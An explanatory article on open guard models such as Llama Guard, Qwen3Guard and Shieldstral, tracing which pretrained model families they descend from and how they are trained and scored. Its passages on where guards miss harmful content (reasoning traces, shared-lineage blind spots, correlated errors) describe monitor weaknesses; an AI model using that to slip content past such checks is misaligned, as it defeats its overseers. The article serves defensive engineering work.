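# Open guard models and the pretrained model families they are built on

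## What is a guard model, and what does it take from the model beneath it?

A guard model is a classifier that labels the prompts or replies of an AI system as safe or unsafe, often with a harm category. It works alongside the system's main model, usually a chat assistant built on a large language model. A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers also train assistants to refuse harmful requests, and a guard adds a second layer outside the assistant. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes such guards as monitors that block or flag content under a safety policy without changing the assistant's weights.

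An open guard is a guard model whose weights anyone can download and run. Meta published Llama Guard in December 2023, and Google, Alibaba, Mistral and several research groups have since published their own. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 guards, ranging from 0.5 billion to 20 billion weights. Developers almost always make a guard by training an existing general language model a little further, so guards with different names and publishers may share most of their training.

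### One prompt and one reply

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) illustrates a guard model's job with a user who asks an assistant how to buy a tiger in America. The assistant tells the user to go to the zoo and steal one.

Before the question reaches the assistant, the surrounding software puts it into a longer prompt and sends that to the guard. The prompt contains an instruction to assess the user's message, a numbered list of unsafe categories with descriptions, the conversation so far, and the required answer format. The correct output for the tiger question is "safe", since a question about buying an animal falls under none of the listed categories. Once the assistant has replied, the software sends the exchange to the guard again with an instruction to assess the assistant's message. The correct output is now "unsafe", followed on a new line by "O3", the code for criminal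 planning. The same weights produce both verdicts, with only the wording of the instruction changed.

A guard's verdict has no effect until the surrounding software acts on it, for instance by withholding the reply or ending the conversation. Harmful content that the guard misses reaches the user, while a false alarm blocks a legitimate request.

Newer assistants often write out their reasoning before they answer, so guards have a third kind of text to check besides prompts and final replies. Wu and colleagues describe a model that was asked how to hide mace from airport security. It listed ways to do so in its reasoning, then refused in its final reply. Of the 18 guards they tested, 14 did best on prompts, less well on final replies and worst on reasoning.

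### The vocabulary of ancestry

A language model consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Pretraining* starts from random weights and adjusts them on a very large body of text until the model predicts the next token well. One complete round of pretraining is a *pretraining run*, and a saved set of weights is a *checkpoint*. The pretrained checkpoint continues text but does not reliably follow requests, so developers usually train it further on examples of requests and good answers to produce an *instruction-tuned model*. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) presents both a pretrained model, Llama 2, and a dialogue version, Llama 2-Chat.

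A guard's *direct base* is the checkpoint its own training started from. Llama Guard's direct base is the pretrained Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, not the Chat version. Google instead started from instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models for its guard (ShieldGemma Team, *ShieldGemma*, 2024).

A *family* is everything that one developer releases under one name, and it can include several pretraining runs. Touvron and colleagues pretrained Llama 2 at four sizes (7, 13, 34 and 70 billion weights), each on 2 trillion tokens. Guards built on the 7-billion and 13-billion models would belong to the same family and would have learned language from the same text, but their weights would come from different pretraining runs.

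A guard's *lineage* is the chain of weights from the guard back to the pretraining run where it began. Lineage is a stricter notion than family, and the chain can have several links. *CompanionSafe* (2026) introduces CompanionGuard, a guard for AI companion apps that is built directly on another guard, Llama Guard 3. Its lineage runs through Llama Guard 3 to Meta's pretraining. CompanionGuard's developers trained it in a single pass through 16,846 examples, which took about half an hour on eight processors.

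A guard model that starts from another guard can inherit some skill at classification as well as language ability. Inan and colleagues further trained both Llama Guard and plain Llama 2 on ToxicChat, a dataset of conversations between users and AI systems, labeled for toxicity. Llama Guard needed only 20% of the data to perform about as well as Llama 2 did with all of it.

Some guards have more than one direct base. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) made the final version of Mistral's guard, described in *Shieldstral*, by blending three checkpoints. They had trained two of these on safety data and gave them shares of 0.6 and 0.3. The third, with a share of 0.1, was an ordinary instruction-tuned Ministral 3B model. All three are Ministral 3B models, so the blend makes the guard's direct base harder to identify than its model family.

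### From text generator to classifier

A general model can rarely do a guard's job without further training. When Inan and colleagues tried the untuned Llama 2 as a classifier, it produced only malformed output, which they could not score. Calvi and colleagues found that the untuned Ministral 3B never flagged a violation. Both teams fixed these problems by fine-tuning.

The simplest method is to fine-tune the model, which means training an existing checkpoint further on a smaller, specialised dataset, until it writes the verdict as text. Each training example pairs a wrapped prompt, like the tiger one, with the correct answer. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability the model assigns to the correct tokens. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. Llama Guard appears to have been trained this way, since Inan and colleagues call their procedure supervised fine-tuning and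 describe no frozen layers or added parts. In some training examples, they deleted the violated category from the list and changed the correct answer to "safe", so that the verdict would depend on the policy supplied with the text.

A guard need not write out a verdict at all. Before a language model emits a token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The developers of Shieldstral phrase each check as a question, such as whether a text promotes violence, and read only the logits for "yes" and "no", written z_yes and z_no. They turn the pair into one number between 0 and 1:

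s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Suppose z_yes is 2.0 and z_no is 0.5. Then exp(2.0) is about 7.39 and exp(0.5) about 1.65, so s is 7.39 / 9.04, or roughly 0.82. This is above the cut-off of 0.5, so the answer is yes and the text counts as a violation. The score depends only on the gap between the logits, so values of 12.0 and 10.5 would also give 0.82. Google's ShieldGemma used an earlier form of the formula with two extra settings, a temperature that stretches or shrinks the gap and a constant that pulls the score towards 0.5. With a temperature of 2, the score in the example would drop to 0.68. Google's developers set the temperature to 1 and the constant to 0 in their published evaluation, which gives the same result as the simpler formula.

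The training that makes the two scores meaningful changes the model's weights, either throughout the network or through the small added matrices described below. Reading the scores doesn't change the weights, and neither does adjusting the cut-off. An operator can lower it from 0.5 to 0.3, for example, to get stricter verdicts.

Another approach is to attach a classification head, a small new layer that outputs class probabilities instead of text. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a guard built this way for streaming, where it must react while the assistant's reply is still appearing. At each token, the pretrained Qwen3 network produces a vector called the last hidden state. The head multiplies this vector by a new matrix, normalises the result, multiplies it by a second new matrix and converts it into probabilities for "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe". A parallel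 matrix gives the harm category. One head scores the user's prompt at its last token, and a separate head scores every token of the reply. In its evaluation, the Qwen Team counted a reply as flagged only when two tokens in a row were classified as unsafe or controversial.

The matrices in these heads are new and contain no weights from Qwen3. The Qwen Team says it trained the heads jointly but does not say whether it kept the Qwen3 weights beneath them fixed. If it did, the heads can distinguish only texts for which Qwen3 already produces different vectors. Some developers instead attach a head to an encoder, usually a much smaller model that processes a whole text at once and outputs scores without generating text.

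LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, addresses the cost of full fine-tuning. The paper that introduced it, *LoRA* (2021), proposed to freeze the pretrained weights and to train only small matrices added to each layer. *BaLoRA* (2026), a later paper on a variant, gives the computation for one layer in a form equivalent to this:

y = Wx + BAx

Here x is the layer's input and y is its output. W is the original weight matrix, with k rows and d columns, and it stays fixed during training. A has r rows and d columns, B has k rows and r columns, and r is small. If k and d are both 4,096 and r is 16, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together hold about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. B usually starts at zero, so the adapted model starts out identical to its base. After training, developers can add the product BA to W and publish a single matrix, any entry of which may differ from the original.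 This matrix has the same size and shape as W, so you can't tell from them that the developers used LoRA.

The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning may make little difference to a guard's accuracy. Calvi and colleagues trained Shieldstral both ways and compared the results by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that the guard flags). LoRA scored 87.1 on one validation set and 84.4 on another, while full fine-tuning scored 87.8 and 83.9. These results come from one team and one base model. Comparisons between guards from different publishers cannot isolate the effect of the training method because, as *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) points out, they vary several factors at once, including the base model and the training data.

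### Pruning and distillation

Developers also make small models from large ones. Pruning, one of the two usual techniques, removes layers or units from a trained model. The remaining weights come from the larger model, even if developers train them further to recover lost performance, so a guard built on a pruned model still descends from the larger model's pretraining run.

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can learn much of the teacher's behaviour without receiving any of the teacher's weights, in which case the teacher is not part of its lineage. LR-Guard, from *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), is an example. Its developers kept Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as a frozen backbone and trained LoRA matrices on top of it, partly by distillation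 from a separate frozen model named Arbiter.

Other models can also shape a guard's training data, and a family tree of weights would not show this influence. The Qwen Team used Qwen3-32B as a teacher to correct labels in the data for Qwen3Guard. Choi and colleagues had three proprietary models, from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, assign harm categories to ExpGuard's data, and kept an example only if at least two models chose the same category.

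### Ten thousand examples and two trillion tokens

By a rough comparison, fine-tuning Llama Guard took far fewer tokens than pretraining Llama 2, the model beneath it. Inan and colleagues labelled 13,997 prompts and replies and used three quarters of them, about 10,500, for fine-tuning and the rest for evaluation. Google's developers used the same number for training ShieldGemma, expressly to match Llama Guard. Llama Guard's fine-tuning ran for 500 steps on eight processors with a batch size of 2. If that means two examples per processor, the model processed 8,000 sequences of at most 4,096 tokens each, or at most 33 million tokens. Llama 2's pretraining covered 2 trillion tokens, at least 60,000 times as many.

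A ratio of that size suggests that the guard's vocabulary, grammar and general knowledge come almost entirely from Llama 2. Some ten thousand examples about weapons, drugs and the like are far too few to teach a network English. Inan and colleagues warn that the guard's training data, and importantly its pretraining data, limit its common-sense knowledge. They also do not guarantee its performance in other languages, because most of the pretraining text and all of the fine-tuning text is in English.

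Llama Guard's fine-tuning dataset is among the smaller ones. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* reports that the widely used open guards were fine-tuned on about 10,000 to 87,000 examples, but the Qwen Team collected 1.19 million for the version of Qwen3Guard that generates its verdicts as text, and Shieldstral's developers assembled about 54 million. For guards with datasets this large, the difference in data between pretraining and fine-tuning is smaller, though pretraining may still use much more.

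The comparison of scale doesn't show where a guard's verdicts come from, because a small dataset can still determine which content a classifier labels unsafe. The following experiments changed the training data but kept the same base model. The Qwen Team found that doubling the proportion of safe examples in the training data moved some borderline test cases from "unsafe" to "safe". When Choi and colleagues left the finance, medicine and law examples out of ExpGuard's training, its F1 on prompts from those fields fell from 93.3 to 85.3. Shieldstral's base went from an F1 of zero to 61.1 after training on public safety data, and to 84.4 once its developers added examples written by a language model.

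The base model may still influence which cases a guard gets wrong. One prompt that Choi and colleagues discuss asks for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset evaluations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk, and a guard must connect the word with that meaning before it can apply a rule about fraud. It could learn this connection from pretraining or from the fine-tuning examples. Finding out which would require applying the same fine-tuning to different base models and comparing their errors.

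### Running two guards together

Shared ancestry matters to anyone who runs two guards together hoping that one will catch what the other misses. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) gives the probability that two safeguards both fail on the same input as p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are their miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses. Two guards that each miss 10% of harmful inputs would both miss 1% if their errors were uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.5 they would both miss 5.5%, so the second guard would still help, but much less than the operator might expect. The evidence linking common origins to common errors comes from general models, not guards. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 349 models' answers to multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were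 both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer more often if they shared a base architecture (by about 8 percentage points) or a developer (by about 7). Accurate models also tended to make the same errors across different architectures and developers, so separate ancestry does not guarantee independent errors. Having different vendors is even weaker evidence of independence, because vendors fine-tune or distil from common bases, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out. An operator who wants two guards that miss different inputs has to trace each one to its pretraining run and then measure how often they fail together.

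## Which guards are built on Meta's Llama?

Meta has published four generations of Llama Guard since December 2023, each built on a newer Llama model. NVIDIA, Roblox and several research groups have also built guards on Llama models. Many of these start from Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-weight model that Llama Guard 3 also uses.

### Meta's first two guards

| Guard | Release | Weights | Direct base |
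|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | December 2023 | 7 billion | Llama 2 7B, pretrained |
| Llama Guard 2 | April 2024 | 8 billion | Llama 3 8B |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | July 2024 | 8 billion | Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | September 2024 | 1 billion | Llama 3.2 1B, pretrained |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | September 2024 | 11 billion | Llama 3.2 11B Vision |
| Llama Guard 4 | April 2025 | 12 billion | Llama 4 Scout, pretrained, then pruned |

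Inan and colleagues built the first Llama Guard on the smallest Llama 2 model available, mainly because it would be cheaper and easier for others to run. To create the training data, they took opening prompts from a harmlessness dataset published by Anthropic and used an internal Llama checkpoint to generate both cooperative and refusing replies. Meta's red team, which normally attacks the company's own models to find weaknesses, then labelled the prompts and replies under six harm categories.

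Llama Guard 2 came out alongside Llama 3 and has 11 categories, including privacy and intellectual property. *LlamaGuard 2 8B* (2024), a listing on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, describes the guard as having 8 billion weights and belonging to the Llama 3 family. Meta's licences are consistent with this. The documentation for Purple Llama, Meta's collection of safety tools, lists the first guard under the Llama 2 licence and Llama Guard 2 under the Llama 3 licence. Prompts in Meta's *Llama Guard 2* documentation also open with a different start marker from the first guard's, and Llama Guard 3 uses this newer marker too. These sources don't show whether Meta started from the pretrained Llama 3 8B or its instruction-tuned version.

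### Three sizes of Llama Guard 3

Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* model card describes the guard as a pretrained Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned for content safety. The guard covers eight languages and 14 hazard categories. Thirteen of the categories follow a list from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Meta added one for attempts to abuse code interpreters, the tools an assistant uses to run programs.

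For Llama Guard 3, Meta reused the English training examples from the first Llama Guard and added human-written and synthetic ones for the new languages and categories. For the code interpreter category, one language model wrote safe and unsafe requests, and another, without safety training, wrote code that complied with them. On Meta's internal English test of replies, Llama Guard 3 scored an F1 of 0.939, against 0.877 for Llama Guard 2, and its false positive rate was 4.0%, against 8.1%. Both the base model and the data had changed, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The test also used the same hazard list as Llama Guard 3's training.

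Two months later, Meta announced the Llama 3.2 models in *Llama 3.2* (2024). They included text models with 1 and 3 billion weights and vision models with 11 and 90 billion. Meta built one guard on the 1-billion-weight text model and another on the 11-billion-weight vision model. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page presents both guards as additions to Llama Guard 3, which is why they share its version number.

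According to Meta's model card, *Llama-Guard-3-1B* is built directly on the pretrained Llama 3.2 1B. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Meta made the 1B and 3B models from Llama 3.1 8B by structured pruning in a single pass. Structured pruning makes the model's matrices smaller, whereas other kinds of pruning only set individual weights to zero. According to the published configurations, Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and represents each token by 4,096 numbers, while Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers and uses 2,048 numbers. A matrix that had 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns therefore keeps a quarter of its entries.

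Cutting this deep damages a model, and Meta used distillation to repair it. According to a copy of Meta's Llama 3.2 card hosted by NVIDIA, the company took the logits of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and used them as token-level targets while it trained the pruned models. Ordinary pretraining has one right answer at each position, the token that actually comes next in the text. With a teacher, the student learns to match a whole set of probabilities. The usual loss at one position is

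L = −Σ q(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, q(v) is the teacher's probability for that token and p(v) is the student's. Suppose the text reads "the patient called the" and the next word is "doctor". If the teacher gives "doctor" a probability of 0.6 and "nurse" 0.3, the student learns from this one sentence that both words fit.

Llama Guard 3 1B descends from Llama 3.1 8B, which supplied both weights and targets, but not from the 70B model, which supplied only targets. Its weights may still be far from the 8B model's. Meta trained the Llama 3.2 text models on up to 9 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as it used to pretrain Llama 2, and training on that scale can move weights a long way from their values after pruning. Llama Guard 3 8B, which was only fine-tuned after Llama 3.1's pretraining, is probably much closer to the common ancestor of the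 two guards.

Meta also produced a version of the 1B guard for phones, *Llama Guard 3 1B INT4*. Its model card describes it as a pruned and quantised form of the 1B guard, which makes this the second round of pruning in its lineage. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, in this case four. Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) report in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* that the model is 440 megabytes, about a seventh of the size of the 1B guard. It produced at least 30 tokens per second on the processor of an ordinary Android phone, and its moderation scores were similar to or better than the larger version's.

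Llama Guard 3 Vision judges prompts that combine text with an image, and the text replies to them. In *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned it from Llama 3.2-Vision, which also goes back to Llama 3.1. The data scientist Jon Krohn (2024) explains that Meta started the vision models from pretrained Llama 3.1 text models, added an image encoder and adapters that pass its output to the text network, and then trained on image-text pairs. Llama 3.1 comes in sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, and only the smallest fits inside the 11-billion-weight vision model. All three sizes of Llama Guard 3 therefore seem to go back to the pretraining of Llama 3.1 8B, as does CompanionGuard, whichever size of Llama Guard 3 its developers used.

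### How Meta made a dense base for Llama Guard 4

Unlike the earlier Llama models, Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, is a mixture-of-experts model. In the earlier models, every token passes through the same feedforward block in each layer. Scout's mixture-of-experts layers contain several parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router that selects which ones process each token. This lets a model store many more weights than it uses on any one token, but all of them must be in memory, which is awkward for a guard that runs alongside another large model.

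Meta's solution appears in NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, a page that reproduces much of Meta's own model card. Each mixture-of-experts layer in the pretrained Scout checkpoint has one shared expert, which processes every token, and sixteen routed experts, of which the router selects one. In simplified form, the layer computes

y = S(x) + g·Rₖ(x)

where S is the shared expert, Rₖ is the routed expert that the router chose and g is the strength the router gives it. Meta deleted all sixteen routed experts and the router from every such layer, which leaves

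y = S(x)

The result is a dense model, meaning that every token passes through the same feedforward weights. Scout has about 109 billion weights and Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion, so about a ninth of the original remains. Meta says it did no further pretraining after the cut, whereas Llama 3.2 1B went through a long period of distillation after pruning. Scout's later layers had been trained on the sum of both terms, but after the cut they received only one. Any adjustment had to come from the safety fine-tuning.

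Llama Guard 4 is built on a newer model than its predecessors, but it was fine-tuned partly on their data. Meta combined the data for Llama Guard 3 8B and Llama Guard 3 Vision, then added prompts with several images and more multilingual text. About three quarters of the mixture was text only. Llama Guard 3 8B had reused the original Llama Guard's English examples, so Llama Guard 4 was probably also trained on some of the judgments that Meta's red team made in 2023.

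The pruned base seems to have been adequate for a guard model. On Meta's internal test of English replies, Llama Guard 4 scored an F1 of 61%, 8 points above Llama Guard 3 8B. On replies in seven other languages, the two guards tied at 51%, though Llama Guard 4 caught slightly fewer of the harmful ones. The largest gain, 17 points over Llama Guard 3 Vision, was on prompts with several images, but the older guard accepts only one image and was given just the last in each prompt. Meta gives no result for a guard built on the whole of Scout, so the effect of removing the routed experts is unknown.

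These percentages also show that an F1 score means little outside its own test. Llama Guard 3 8B scored 0.939 on English replies in its own model card, but the same guard scored about 53% on English replies in the Llama Guard 4 card. Meta used an in-house test both times, but the figures in the Llama Guard 4 card are averages that weight thirteen harm categories equally, so weak results in rare categories count as much as results in common ones.

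On its *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page for Llama Guard 4, Meta recommends the model as a drop-in replacement for the 8B and 11B versions of Llama Guard 3, including in systems whose assistant is still a Llama 3 model. Operators who make the switch keep the same publisher, product name and most of the harm categories, but may not realize they are also changing the pretrained model the guard is built on.

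### Has Meta released a later guard?

Llama Guard 4 appears to be the latest in the series. The best evidence is the menu on Meta's page for *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, which lists Llama Guard 4 and no later guard. The page also links to Meta's Muse Glimmer, whose release Hugging Face (2026) dates to 10 August 2026, so Meta must have updated the page after that date, more than fifteen months after releasing Llama Guard 4. Despite its name, Llama Prompt Guard 2 is not built on a Llama model but is a pair of small encoders that detect attacks on an assistant.

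*Life After Llama*, a 2026 news analysis, describes Meta's turn from downloadable Llama models to Muse Spark, which it kept proprietary. Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark, but did not release a guard with it. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) lists the full weights, two compressed versions, an image encoder and a small drafting model that speeds up generation. Meta tested Muse Glimmer with safeguards that filtered prompts and replies, but did not name them. In *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*, the repository for the compressed versions, Meta recommends that developers add their own guardrails, again without naming one. A developer who wants an open guard from Meta for Muse Glimmer still has to use one from the Llama line.

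### Guards from other publishers

NVIDIA's first open guards, the Aegis models of 2024, started from a guard instead of a general model. NVIDIA took Llama Guard and trained LoRA matrices on top of it, using a safety dataset of its own that is also called Aegis. Each adapted matrix in such a guard is a sum:

W(Aegis) = W(Llama 2) + Δ + BA

Here Δ is the change that Meta made when it turned Llama 2 7B into Llama Guard, and BA is the change that NVIDIA added. NVIDIA published two versions, Defensive and Permissive. Defensive was trained to classify examples that annotators had marked "needs caution" as unsafe, and Permissive was trained to classify them as safe. The two versions therefore give different verdicts on borderline text, but the first two terms of the sum are the same for both.

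NVIDIA fine-tuned other base models besides Llama on its Aegis dataset, so the name Aegis does not identify a guard's base model. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024) mentions NeMo43B-Defensive, which NVIDIA made by fine-tuning its own 43-billion-parameter language model on Aegis data. NVIDIA had pretrained that model on 1.1 trillion tokens.

For Aegis 2.0, NVIDIA collected a new dataset and switched to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. It released the resulting guard as NemoGuard. The successor, Nemotron Safety Guard v3, uses the same base, again with LoRA, according to NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* page. It sorts unsafe text into 23 categories and handles nine languages, including Mandarin, Arabic and Japanese, which are not among the eight that Llama Guard 3 supports. NVIDIA has built other guards,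 including recent ones, on Google's Gemma.

The gaming platform Roblox built Roblox Guard 1.0, published in 2025, on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The research guards GuardReasoner and BingoGuard also have versions built on Llama 3.1 8B.

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, made two classifiers for HarmBench, its 2024 benchmark of attacks on language models. Each receives a description of one harmful behaviour and a model's reply, and judges whether the reply carries out that behaviour, which is a narrower job than most guards do. The main classifier is built on Llama 2 13B. The other, for use while researchers are still developing an attack or a defence, is built on Mistral 7B, which is not a Llama model. The first Llama Guard is built on Llama 2 7B, which was pretrained separately from the 13B model.

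### The guards that begin at Llama 3.1 8B

| Guard | Publisher | Where its own training started |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Meta | Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Meta | Llama 3.2 1B, pruned from Llama 3.1 8B |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Meta | Llama 3.2 11B Vision, an extension of Llama 3.1 8B |
| NemoGuard (Aegis 2.0) | NVIDIA | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | NVIDIA | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
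| Roblox Guard 1.0 | Roblox | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| LR-Guard | Academic researchers | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| CompanionGuard | Academic researchers | Llama Guard 3 |

Every model in the table goes back to one pretraining run, since Meta made the Instruct version from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. Meta trained the Instruct version to decline harmful requests, so a guard built on it starts with some of Meta's standards for what is harmful. NVIDIA's LoRA matrices leave the Instruct weights unchanged, so the effects of that training are still present in its guard. Llama Guard 3 8B did not have that training and learned to identify harm from its classification examples and the pretraining text. Testing would be needed to show whether the guards make different mistakes as a result.

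All of these guards could plausibly make the same mistakes when classifying a text requires facts they lack. Meta warns that some categories, such as defamation, intellectual property and elections, can require up-to-date factual knowledge, and that Llama Guard 3's knowledge may be limited by its pretraining data. For example, a false claim about a politician is hard for a guard to detect if its training data didn't include the relevant facts. If Llama 3.1 8B lacks a fact, Llama Guard 3 8B, Nemotron Safety Guard v3 and Roblox Guard will probably lack it too, unless it appeared in one guard's own training examples.

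Llama Guard 3 8B and Nemotron Safety Guard v3 share a pretraining run, although competing companies fine-tuned them on different data and with different categories. Llama Guard 3 8B and Llama Guard 4 are both from Meta and share safety data, but their weights come from different pretraining runs. It is not obvious which pair would share fewer mistakes, because shared safety data can cause shared errors, as can shared pretraining.

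### Are Llama 2, 3, 3.1 and 4 separate pretraining runs?

Meta almost certainly pretrained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 4 separately, without reusing the weights of an earlier generation. Each generation has a different tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, Llama 3 about 128,000 and Llama 4 about 202,000. The change from Llama 2 to Llama 3 is why the prompts for Llama Guard and Llama Guard 2 have different start markers. A developer can in principle fit a new vocabulary to old weights, but the networks differ in other ways too. Llama 3 8B has wider feedforward blocks than Llama 2 7B, and Llama 4 Scout has experts and a router, which no earlier Llama model had. Meta also describes Llama 4 as natively multimodal, with images and text combined from the start of pretraining, whereas it added vision to Llama 3.1 after pretraining.

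It is less clear whether Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B from scratch or by training Llama 3 8B further. The two models have the same tokenizer and layer sizes, so Meta could have started from the older one. Meta's model cards give a pretraining data cut-off of March 2023 for Llama 3 8B and December 2023 for Llama 3.1 8B, and the newer model accepts prompts up to sixteen times as long. Either a new training run or further training on more recent and longer texts would explain both differences. Meta's technical report on this generation does not help much, since it uses the name Llama 3 for the 3.1 models.

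Llama Guard 2 is the only guard whose lineage depends on how Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B. If Meta pretrained that model from random weights, Llama Guard 2 has its own lineage, and the Llama Guard series comes from four pretraining runs. If Meta continued from Llama 3 8B, the series comes from three, and Llama Guard 2 shares its ancestor with Llama Guard 3 and with the guards that NVIDIA and Roblox built on Llama 3.1.

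## Which guards are built on Alibaba's Qwen?

Alibaba released Qwen3Guard in September 2025, almost two years after Meta released Llama Guard. Alibaba Cloud's announcement, *Qwen3Guard*, presents it as the first guard in the Qwen family. Academic researchers had built guards on Qwen models by then, and Alibaba and other teams have since released several more. The guards are built on three generations of the family (Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5), and some are built on Qwen3Guard itself.

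### Qwen3Guard

Qwen3Guard consists of six models: two versions, Gen and Stream, each in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion weights. Qwen3Guard-Gen reads a whole prompt or reply and writes its verdict as text. The verdict includes a severity label, a harm category and, for replies, whether the assistant refused. Qwen3Guard-Stream uses the classification heads described earlier to score a reply token by token. According to Qwen's Chinese-language announcement, the surrounding software sends the user's prompt to the assistant and to Stream at the same time, so the software can stop the exchange early if the prompt is unsafe.

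According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Gen is built directly on the instruction-tuned Qwen3 model of the same size. Qwen's model card for the 0.6B version instead lists the pretrained checkpoint, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, as the base. Alibaba made the instruction-tuned model from that checkpoint, so the guard descends from it either way. For Stream, the report mentions only "pre-trained Qwen3 models", which could mean the pretrained checkpoints or the instruction-tuned models.

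About 59% of Qwen3Guard-Gen's 1.19 million training examples were replies and 41% were prompts. Chinese made up 27% of the data and English 22%. Many examples were synthetic. The team wrote safe and unsafe prompts in pairs with similar wording, such as "How to make a cake" and "How to make a bomb", so that the guard would not treat the word "make" as a sign of danger. Instruction-tuned models rarely produce unsafe replies, so the team generated these with pretrained models such as Qwen2.5-72B-Base. Several Qwen models then voted on labels for the unlabelled examples, so Alibaba's models supplied both Qwen3Guard's base and many of its labels.

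Besides "safe" and "unsafe", Qwen3Guard has the label "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the operator's policy. The team had few examples of this kind, so it used disagreement between models to find more:

1. It split the training data into two halves.
2. On each half it trained a strict model and a loose one, by changing the proportions of safe and unsafe examples.
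3. It applied each pair of models to the half they had not seen.
4. It labelled an example controversial if the strict and loose models disagreed about it.

A "controversial" label therefore often means that a modest change in the training mix was enough to change how a model classified the text, not necessarily that people disagreed about it. Operators can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode), and the better mode depends on the test. On ToxicChat, the 4B guard had an F1 of 69.5 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On NVIDIA's Aegis test, it had 90.8 in strict mode and 76.3 in loose mode.

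Training Stream required more detailed labels, because it has to learn at which token a reply becomes unsafe. The team cut each harmful reply off after every token and had several language models continue it. If Gen classified at least 85% of the continuations as unsafe or controversial, the text up to that token was flagged. Language models sometimes continue harmless text in a harmful way, so the team then used Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model, to classify the flagged text without any continuation. The first token to fail both checks was labeled as the point where the reply became harmful. Stream was therefore trained on labels based partly on Gen's classifications, though the report doesn't describe Stream as starting from Gen's weights.

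### How larger Qwen3 models taught the smaller ones

Alibaba pretrained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, according to its May 2025 technical report. The report does not describe pruning large models into small ones. Qwen3 0.6B also has fewer layers than Qwen3 8B (28 rather than 36) and represents each token with fewer numbers (1,024 rather than 4,096). Each size therefore seems to come from its own pretraining run, unlike Llama 3.2 1B, which was pruned from a larger model.

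After pretraining the smaller models, Alibaba instruction-tuned them by distillation from larger ones. It first trained them to reproduce answers generated by larger models. It then had them generate their own answers and trained them to bring their token probabilities closer to those that Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B assigned to the same text. Alibaba used this method for all its Qwen3 models of 14 billion weights or fewer, including every size that Qwen3Guard is built on.

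By the strict definition, the three sizes of Qwen3Guard have three separate lineages, but they share much the same pretraining text, the same teachers and the same safety data. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B could have influenced the guards through both their base models and their labels, since the Qwen Team used the first to correct Qwen3Guard's labels and the second as one of the voters. If either model is wrong about what is harmful, the error could reach the guards by either route.

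When an operator uses the 0.6B guard as a fast filter and the 8B guard as a second check, the larger guard may well catch things the smaller one misses, because it has more capacity. But the two are probably less independent than their separate pretraining runs suggest. Their average F1 scores on English prompts are close, at 88.1 and 90.0, though we can't tell from these scores whether they miss the same prompts.

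### Guards that start from Qwen3Guard

Two research teams have used Qwen3Guard-Gen as a direct base. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard for AI agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a file system. AdaGuard reads an operator's rules and a record of what the agent did, then lists the rules the agent broke. It comes in the same three sizes as Qwen3Guard, each built on the Gen model of the same size. AdaGuard-4B therefore descends from pretrained Qwen3 4B, through instruction-tuned Qwen3 4B and then Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B.

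The team fine-tuned all the weights on 10,939 examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward the guard for listing exactly the right rules. On the team's own test, AdaGuard-4B judged 89.3% of cases correctly. Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B judged 59.0% correctly and found only 27% of the violations. AdaGuard-4B's ability to apply new rules to an agent's actions evidently did not come from Qwen3Guard, though starting from Qwen3Guard may have made it easier to learn.

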